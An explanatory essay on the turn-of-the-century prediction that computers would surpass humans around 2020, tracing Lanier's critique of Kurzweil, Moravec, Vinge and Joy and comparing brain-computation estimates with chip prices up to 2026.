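# The prediction that computers would surpass humans and remake the physical world by about 2020, and the case against it

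## What was predicted, and by whom

Around the year 2000, some prominent technologists expected computers to overtake human intelligence within a few decades and then gain control over matter and life. The best-known summary of this prediction came from an opponent, the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he wrote that believers expected biology and physics to merge with computer science, so that living things and physical objects would become as easy to change as software. They thought computers were improving so quickly that they would overwhelm everything else that processes information, including people. Life on Earth would then change fundamentally, "maybe in about the year 2020", and being human after that would be either impossible or very different from anything we can now know.

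Lanier thought this was wrong and called it an eschatology, the theologians' word for a doctrine of last things, such as the end of the world. But he also wrote that he was happier than ever to be working in computer science. According to Harvey Blume in The American Prospect, Lanier had coined the term "virtual reality" while still in his twenties and had founded VPL, the first business to try to build it. In 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a project to let people in different places meet in a shared simulated room over the internet. His essay's title refers to the half he left out, which would have praised the computer culture he liked.

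Lanier named three people as sources of the prediction: Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built the first reading machine for the blind; Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; and Eric Drexler, who had proposed a technology for building objects molecule by molecule. He also argued that their forecasts followed from a worldview that the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had expressed most sharply, though he admitted he did not know whether either man accepted the forecasts.

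Lanier's name for that view was "cybernetic totalism". The first word comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose cybernetics compared steering a ship with the feedback in a device such as a thermostat. Lanier admired the comparison and objected only to treating it as the one true account of everything. He listed six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
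2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or does not matter because it is some kind of side effect.
4. Darwin's account of biology, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer hardware, will speed up the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will very soon overwhelm people and change life on Earth fundamentally.

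The sixth belief, which Lanier called "cybernetic eschatology", is the prediction itself. Lanier wrote that the other five must come before it, but Kurzweil, the most prominent believer in the sixth, agreed with Lanier in rejecting the third. Kurzweil held that consciousness is the most important question about what exists. Lanier asked readers to judge his technical case, which concerns the gap between ideal computers and real ones, separately from his philosophy.

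The essay existed by September 2000, although the website Edge, which published it, now dates it to November. A reprint on Kurzweil's site, *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"*, gives September as the original date, and Fabulich (2000) quoted the six beliefs to a mailing list on 29 September. Wired magazine ran the essay in December, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jaron Lanier*.

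### The growth of computing power

Most of these forecasts rely on Moore's law. Strictly, this is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. People in this debate mostly used the term more loosely, for the falling price of computation. Lanier, for example, used it to mean that the computing speed a fixed sum of money buys doubles about every eighteen months.

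Growth of this kind is exponential, meaning the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If speed doubles every year and a half, after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/1.5). That is a factor of about a thousand after 15 years and about a million after 30. Lanier used the same figure when he guessed that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years.

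A machine with a thousandth of the power someone wants is only ten doublings short, so the weakness of existing computers did not trouble the forecasters much. The forecast dates are also sensitive to the doubling time, so two people who agree that growth is exponential can still differ by a decade about the date. By 2001, Kurzweil thought that the price-performance of processors was doubling about once a year, and at that rate the factor of a million takes twenty years instead of thirty.

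The usual unit of computer speed in the 1990s was MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary operation such as adding two numbers. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, scaled up from the retina to estimate the human brain's computing power at about 100 million MIPS. The most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. On that estimate, the best machines needed only about five more doublings in speed to match a brain, while an affordable machine needed many more.

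### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea is older than the hardware trend. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* is the mathematician Ulam's (1958) memoir of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero. Ulam mentioned neither a thinking machine nor a date in that sentence.

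In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, which had about three months left when Lanier's essay appeared. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he wrote that human survival depended on building it early.

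Drexler added the control of matter, proposing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) tiny machines that would put molecules where an engineer wanted them. In the book's opening pages, which survive in the later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he complained that present technology handles atoms only in "unruly herds". The home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1987) presented the idea as a breakthrough of "the coming years", with the backing of the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. Drexler was more careful about timing. In *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of a later book that the Foresight Institute hosts, he and his co-authors called the timetable for nanotechnology unpredictable.

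The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the Singularity, a point where existing models of the world stop working. He noted that von Neumann, in speaking of a singularity, seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to it. Because enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

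Vinge described three routes to superhuman intelligence besides artificial intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might join so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He thought joining people more closely with computers was probably easier than building a mind from nothing. He also expected many false starts in developing the software for a thinking machine, so such machines would probably arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

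In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that the performance of artificial intelligence tends to improve as quickly as researchers get faster computers, and he predicted that cheap machines with the power of a brain would be available in the 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) made a case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the 21st century.

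Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* followed in 1999 and brought these ideas to a much larger public. According to the Christian Science Monitor's review, *'Human' machines*, the book predicted that between 2020 and 2025 people would be able to scan an entire human brain, and a $1,000 computer would match its processing power. It also predicted that during the 2020s most people would have implants in their nervous systems to improve their senses and memory. The publisher of Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity is Nearer* says his earlier books predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

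### Bill Joy's article

Lanier was partly answering *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a Wired article that had already drawn public attention to the prediction. In it, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems, described how he had come to take the prediction seriously. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would become robots or fuse with them, and he gave Joy part of the unpublished book. Joy later read Moravec, who compared the effect of superior robots on people to the arrival of northern mammals in South America, which wiped out almost all the marsupials there.

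A third conversation removed two of Joy's doubts. He had expected Moore's law to reach physical limits around 2010, and physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that Moore's law could hold for another thirty years and that by 2030 manufacturers could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also thought a breakthrough to assemblers, Drexler's machines for placing molecules, was quite likely within twenty years.

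Joy feared self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a molecular machine might copy itself, and a small group with the right knowledge might release one. He did not claim to know how to write an intelligent program. He had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and he said that people tend to overestimate their design abilities. Lanier made a similar complaint about software and found it reassuring, but Joy took it as another reason for caution.

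The Mail & Guardian reported that Wired's editor, Katrina Heron, had chosen Joy for his reputation as a sane and socially conscious man. By July, Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, was writing about the "buzz" around the article, Joy's appearances at forums sponsored by the Aspen Institute, and an interview on CNN.

### Whose date was 2020?

These authors predicted dates for different events. The table separates the point when hardware matches the brain, the point when machine intelligence reaches or passes the human level, and the transformation of the world that follows.

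| Author | Hardware matches the brain | Intelligence reaches or passes the human level | The world is transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | – | probably before 2001 | follows the intelligence explosion |
| Drexler, 1986 | – | near future, by Vinge's account | no firm date |
| Vinge, 1993 | – | 2005 to 2030 | shortly afterwards |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s, in cheap machines | in step with hardware | robots eventually succeed people |
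| Bostrom, 1998 | depends on the estimate of the brain | by about 2033 | – |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2001 | by 2020, for $1,000 | about 2030 | perhaps 2040 or 2050 |
| Joy, 2000 | about 2030 | possible by 2030 | assemblers by about 2020 |
| Lanier's summary, 2000 | about 2020 | about 2020 | about 2020 |

Only Lanier's row has the same year in every column, and Kurzweil objected to this. In his *Postscript* on Kurzweil, in November 2000, Lanier had also written that Kurzweil expected the Singularity about a quarter of the way into the century. Kurzweil rejected both dates in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). The year 2020 was his date for hardware alone, when $1,000 would buy enough computation to emulate a human brain, and he expected the software to take until around 2030. The Singularity, which he defined for this purpose as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates the purely biological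 kind, would come later, perhaps in 2040 or 2050. He also rejected the word "doom", since he regarded the change as a continuation of evolution and, on balance, a good thing.

Lanier was also imprecise about Joy's dates. He wrote that Joy accepted the view of Kurzweil and others that Moore's law would produce autonomous machines, perhaps by 2020, but Joy's own date for an intelligent robot was 2030.

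Forecasters did give 2020 as a date, but for several narrower claims. Kurzweil used it for a prediction about the price of hardware, and Joy used it, roughly, for the arrival of assemblers. Patrick Arnett, an IBM researcher quoted by Drexler and his co-authors, expected transistors to shrink to the size of atoms by "2020 or so". Lanier's sentence combines such claims. Vinge, whom Lanier did not mention, came closest to the combined prediction. His range of dates includes 2020, and he expected the upheaval to follow within months or even days.

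Checking the prediction in 2020 would have tested something Kurzweil never forecast. The date matters less to Lanier's argument that better hardware does not bring better software with it. If he is right, ten or thirty extra years of faster chips would not help.

### The steps of the argument

Behind the different dates lies a common line of reasoning. None of these authors sets it out in quite this form, but it runs as follows:

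1. A cheap computer comes to match the raw processing power of the human brain.
2. The exponential trend that produced this computer continues, so that machines soon have far more power than a brain.
3. Somebody, or some automatic process, produces software that turns this power into intelligence.
4. Intelligent machines design better machines, which design better ones still.
5. The resulting intelligence masters biotechnology and nanotechnology, and so gains control of life and matter.

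The prediction fails if any of its five steps fails, so it is less likely than the separate steps make it sound. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps succeed, should give the whole prediction only about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵).

Some of the steps can be bypassed, however, which brings the odds back up. Vinge's route through improved human brains needs no thinking software. Joy expected assemblers about ten years before intelligent robots, which would put much of step 5 ahead of steps 3 and 4. Lanier would have rejected that order, because he argued that designing any particular complicated thing out of DNA or molecules would be so hard that computers would have to become superintelligent engineers before results could be quick and cheap.

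Lanier objected mainly to step 3. He was willing to suppose that hardware would keep improving for another twenty or thirty years, a prospect he found dizzying, but he doubted that anyone knew how to write the program. He wrote that if the forecasts had any credibility at all, the most important question about the future of mankind was whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature. He accepted step 1 only for the sake of argument, saying that nobody yet knew enough to measure brains against computers.

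## When a cheap computer would match the brain

Lanier had a point that brains are hard to measure against computers, because a brain has no published speed. Moravec tried to get around this by finding a piece of nervous tissue that does a job computers can also do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye.

### Moravec's calculation from the retina

The retina does more than detect light. Its cells compare neighbouring parts of the image, and about a million nerve fibres carry the results to the rest of the brain. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene, and he estimated that the retina processes about ten of these million-point images a second. Robot vision programs did something similar with video, using about 100 computer instructions for each edge or movement they detected. The retina's work therefore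 comes to:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second

Moravec estimated that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions a second.

Moravec had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, not a simulation of the brain cell by cell. A computer running 10¹⁴ instructions a second would have 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, and he admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), he called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

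Moravec checked the figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Kasparov played about as well as Deep Blue, and Moravec thought a great player could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he concluded that the two estimates agreed.

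This is weak support, because nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov was using. If the fraction was one part in 3,000, the match would imply a brain a hundred times as powerful. Deep Blue's designers also did not try to make it think like a person, so it may have needed a different amount of computation to play as well as he did.

Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 100 million MIPS within about a decade, but he did not expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available cheaply. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, less than a human worker, so he forecast them for the 2020s.

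Moravec was wrong to think that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, argued that the $1,000 threshold was far too low. A computer that did the work of a $50-an-hour employee for three years would be worth about $1 million, so somebody would build one when the hardware cost that much, a little over a decade before Moravec's date. But she assumed that each machine would replace only one worker. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and a machine shared in this way can earn back a much higher price. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

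### Kurzweil's figure and later estimates

Kurzweil's estimate in Edge's *The Singularity* was higher, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10¹⁶ and moved his date for a $1,000 machine to around 2023. The 10¹⁶ figure was for imitating what each region of the brain does. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹, based on 10¹¹ neurons, 10³ connections per neuron, 10² signals a second through each connection and 10³ calculations per signal.

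Kurzweil may since have lowered his estimate to Moravec's. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of Kurzweil's latest book, reports that he now estimates 10¹⁴. However, *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) says he has consistently used 10¹⁶, although it cites his 2005 book for that claim.

The most careful estimate since then is by Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how much computing power would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can perform. He argued that the computing power "equivalent" to a brain is poorly defined, like the number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge. It is clearer to ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job.

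His unit was the floating-point operation per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. The method he trusted most starts with the signals between neurons:

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other.
2. Each neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
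3. Between 1 and 100 operations should be enough to model the effect of one signal.

This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought would also cover learning and the processes that determine whether a neuron fires. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

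Carlsmith also found two problems with Moravec's method. First, the retina does more than find edges and movement. It can also anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting, for example. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, though Carlsmith was very unsure of this and suspected that the networks were inefficient. Second, the scaling factor is uncertain, because the brain is anywhere from a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina figure could therefore give 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and scaling up the neural networks' figure would give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

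Later work has not narrowed the range much. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and multiplies it by 10 to 100 because brains are so efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and adopts 10¹⁶, but says the question has "no canonical answer". *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues for a somewhat lower figure than Carlsmith's. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, mostly because it assumes that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Carlsmith used the much lower rates he thought real neurons have.

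Copying a brain could take far more computing power than matching its abilities. Grace quotes a 2008 study by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg that put the requirement at 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the copy must include. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists the necessary level of detail as an unsolved question.

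### How far an error moves the date

Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 100, which is only 6.6 doublings on an exponential trend, since 2^6.6 is about 100. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 12 months, the higher estimate delays the predicted date by about 7 years. If it doubles every 18 months, the delay is 10 years. A large error in estimating the brain's computing power can therefore cause only a modest error in the date.

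This tolerance has limits. Vinge described a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, where most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might be too weak by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or 33 to 50 years, so even the largest computers would not catch up until between 2025 and 2042. Vinge thought that in this case the Singularity might never come, because hardware progress would stall first.

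A doubling time of 12 to 18 months was also optimistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every 1.7 years since 2023. Its older survey, *Trends in GPU price performance*, lists measurements as slow as one doubling every 4.4 years. At that rate, if the trend continues, the hundredfold difference between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates would take 29 years to cover.

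### What $1,000 buys in 2026

According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second. Bit-operations are counted by multiplying the number of operations by the number of binary digits in each number. For 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI, $1,000 therefore bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations a second. If that figure kept growing at its recent rate of 49 percent a year, it would reach about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ by the end of 2026.

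A thousand dollars now buys roughly the computing power Moravec thought would match a brain, within the decade he predicted. It buys about a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. The table shows what the computing power in several estimates would cost at end-of-2025 prices, and the year in which $1,000 would buy it if computing power per dollar kept doubling every 1.7 years.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Cost of the chips | $1,000 is enough in |
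|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $1,100 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | $11,000 | about 2031 |
| Kurzweil in 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $110,000 | about 2037 |
| Carlsmith, top of his main range | 10¹⁷ | $1.1 million | about 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, least detailed copy | 10¹⁸ | $11 million | about 2048 |
| Carlsmith, under 10 percent chance of needing more | 10²¹ | $11 billion | about 2065 |

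If Grace's $1 million is the right threshold, every estimate up to about 10¹⁷ is already affordable.

Kurzweil's 2020 date for the hardware was too early. In that year, Carlsmith priced a leading chip, the V100, at about $10,000 for up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A thousand dollars therefore bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s, 2,000 times less than the 2 × 10¹⁶ Kurzweil had specified. His revised date of 2023 was also too early. *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that, by his own data, $1,000 of computing fell short by a factor of about a hundred. He had expected the computing a dollar buys to double every year, but it grew more slowly. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he wrote that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which works out to one doubling about every 16 months.

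Moravec's number counts instructions, while a modern chip's speed is given in floating-point operations, so comparing them requires a conversion. An instruction may only move a number from one place to another, and on older machines a single multiplication could take several steps. Grace used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers to convert Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. On that conversion, $1,000 of AI chips reached his threshold in early 2023. The difference is only a few years, and both dates fall in the 2020s.

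Other complications are harder to quantify. Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, and real programs run slower. Its prices cover only the chip, not the rest of the computer, and nobody can buy just $1,000 worth of a chip like Nvidia's H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025. AI chips are also specialized, though less so than Deep Blue, and reach their top speeds only on the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. Moravec noted that Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS applied only to chess and that its general-purpose power was about a thousand MIPS.

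Matching the brain also takes memory, which Epoch AI's measure leaves out. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains, ahead of raw processing power.

### Whether equal power means equal ability

This comparison matters little unless computing power is related to intelligence. Moravec thought the history of robotics showed that it was. In his account, a robot with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could track a complicated grey patch, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a rough sense of three-dimensional space.

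He used the same idea to explain why artificial intelligence had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still had only about 1 MIPS available. Funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so researchers moved from machines that cost millions of dollars to $100,000 minicomputers and then to $10,000 workstations, and each move cancelled the gains from better hardware. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and drive vehicles across country. Chess also supported his case, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily while the rest of the field stalled.

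This is decent evidence that too little computing power limits what programs can do. It is much weaker evidence that enough power will produce the ability, because methods were changing at the same time. Moravec noted that the better reading and speech programs of the 1990s learned from examples, while older ones had relied on hand-written rules. Power and ability can also be only loosely connected, as one of his own examples shows. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, which by his measure had about one two-millionth of the power of a brain.

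Grace calculated that by 2015 anyone could run Moravec's 100 million MIPS for about $3 an hour. She wrote that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have happened. It had not, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so most of the fall must come from more efficient programs and from market forces such as competition. The same computing power can therefore do more each year, and no single number of operations per second can mark the point where a machine becomes as capable as a person.

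Today's language models allow a rough comparison with the brain estimates. According to *Hostages* (2026), the largest have 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. As a rule of thumb, a network performs about two operations per parameter for each word it produces. A model writing fifty words a second, much faster than anyone can talk, would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is no more than Moravec's figure for a whole brain. His estimate therefore looks generous for work with words. But he thought the brain's real strength lay in seeing and moving, which evolution had been improving for hundreds of millions of years, and we can infer little about the computing power those abilities need from the amount needed for writing.

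Training takes far more computing. *GATE* puts GPT-4's training at about 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A brain working at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to do as much, and one at Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ would need about 32. *Hostages* estimates that the largest models train on about 10¹³ words, while a person encounters perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ by adulthood.

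Carlsmith pointed out in 2020 that a computer able to run a humanlike program may exist long before anyone can afford to train such a program. Forecasts based on when a $1,000 computer would match the brain leave out the cost of training. Moravec partly anticipated this cost in 1998, when he suggested that factories might use supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor to learn from large sets of examples, and then copy the results into every robot they sold.

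## Whether exponential trends can be carried forward

Predictions of how much computing $1,000 will buy in 2037 depend on prices continuing to fall until then. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves faster the better it already is, because people use each generation of tools to make the next. He added that people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful, which speeds it up further. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil expected a new method to take over each time. He applied this "law of accelerating returns" to biological evolution as well as to machines.

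### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil worked the idea out for computing. In his equations, *V* is the computing speed that a dollar buys and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He made two assumptions:

1. Speed is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *c*₁*W*.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed: d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*.

Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so both knowledge and speed do.

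Kurzweil's data seemed to show growth faster than exponential. In his plot of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. To explain this, he added a third quantity, total spending on computing, which also grows exponentially. The growth rate then rises exponentially too, and he called the result "double exponential" growth. The algebra in the 2001 essay gives slower growth, with an exponent that grows with *t*², but *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has the right formula.

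The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, that doubling the available computing power always doubles the rate of discovery, however much people already know. If discoveries instead get harder to make, so that the rate rises only with the square root of computing power, knowledge grows roughly as *t*², which is slower than exponential growth. If the rate rises with the square of knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date. Kurzweil rejected that case because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy. The equations alone therefore cannot show that growth will be exponential, because that depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Kurzweil used his graphs as evidence on that question.

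### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil claimed that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2001. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. His total comes out if each decade counts at the rate it reaches at its end, so that the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

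This is too high, because the rate would climb gradually through each decade. Kurzweil's claim of a century of progress in 25 calendar years also fits this way of counting. The table compares it with two others.

| How the rate counts | Years of progress in a century | Years of progress in the first 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| At each decade's closing rate | 20,460 | 100 |
| Rising continuously | about 14,800 | about 67 |
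| At each decade's opening rate | 10,230 | 50 |

Even the lowest figures are enormous, so the method of counting barely weakens the claim. The bigger problem is that progress in general, unlike speed per dollar, has no unit, so nobody knows what a year of it is. Kurzweil measured it by the time between "paradigm shifts", such as the invention of the wheel or the arrival of the World Wide Web, so the answer depends on which events one counts. His 25 years ended in 2026, and there is no agreed way to check whether they contained a century of progress.

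Kurzweil's one concrete example was self-replicating nanotechnology, which a Nobel laureate on a panel had said was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take that long at the current rate of progress, but he concluded that progress would speed up enough for it to take 25 years. That would put it at about 2025, and nobody has built such a machine.

The historian Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, tries to reduce the claim to absurdity. He starts from Kurzweil's later version, in which the whole twentieth century equals 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the next equal amount of progress takes 14 years, and the one after that takes 7. Bess keeps halving the interval until, after about 27 years, a century's worth of change takes eight hours. This is unfair to Kurzweil, because intervals that keep halving imply growth that becomes infinite on a definite date,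 a kind of growth he rejected. If the rate instead doubles every decade, it is about 6.5 times the original after 27 years, and the same amount of progress takes about three years.

### Lanier's postscript and Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil and Lanier both spoke at an event in Atlanta, where Kurzweil showed a series of exponential curves as a "countdown" to the Singularity. In the postscript he wrote afterwards, Lanier suspected Kurzweil of choosing points to fit the curves he wanted, and used the space programme to show how easy that is. A graph running from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the time would make space exploration appear to be dying out. Lanier didn't believe it was, although he had heard opponents of NASA's budget make that argument.

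He also complained that Kurzweil put different sorts of events in one graph as if they were the same. One slide began with events such as the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals appeared in a geologically short time, and ended with modern technology.

Kurzweil's 2005 book contains graphs of this kind. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled their data and knew its weaknesses well. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he explained that he had collected fourteen lists of milestones in the history of the universe. One list had come without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Part of the data came from a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only one list covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil added the average of thirteen of the lists as a fifteenth, then claimed fifteen independent sources.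 Lanier's suspicion was therefore justified for the history of life.

The objection that the trend came from selecting data points was much less justified for computing. Kurzweil answered that adding more machines to his graphs only made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought some calculating device from about 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. Nobody could find such a device, so selection cannot explain that graph's upward trend.

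Lanier's best-known example is the dinosaurs, which grew larger and larger in what he took to be an arms race. He imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting that their descendants would soon stand on tiptoe and touch the moon. Kurzweil replied that greater size may or may not help an animal, since a smaller one can be more agile, whereas better price-performance always helps a technology. That is a good reason to expect people to keep wanting cheaper computing, but not to expect that they can keep getting it. Lanier's point was that dinosaurs could not have grown without limit, whether or not size helped them.

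Speed of travel is a closer comparison than dinosaurs. A commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that top speeds in aerospace rose exponentially until people reached space, then stopped rising. Kurzweil attributed the levelling off in transport to telephone calls and virtual meetings, which now did much of what journeys used to do. If he is right, a trend can stop even when further gains would still be useful, because people would rather spend their effort elsewhere.

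Lanier also recalled a 1966 forecast in Time magazine that by 2000 automation would have freed all Americans from working for a living, and that each would receive a yearly stipend of $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 money. Kurzweil replied that one wrong forecast does not discredit all discussion of trends. But in Lanier's example, productivity did keep growing exponentially, and people went on working anyway. Lanier suggested several reasons, including growing inequality and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit. The prediction about computers could fail in the same way, because computation could keep getting cheaper without bringing the expected transformation.

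### Whether a new method always takes over

Kurzweil argued that each technology's growth follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but that innovation joins successive S-curves into a continuing exponential. He counted five kinds of computing hardware so far: electromechanical calculators, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes and keep the vacuum. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth kind.

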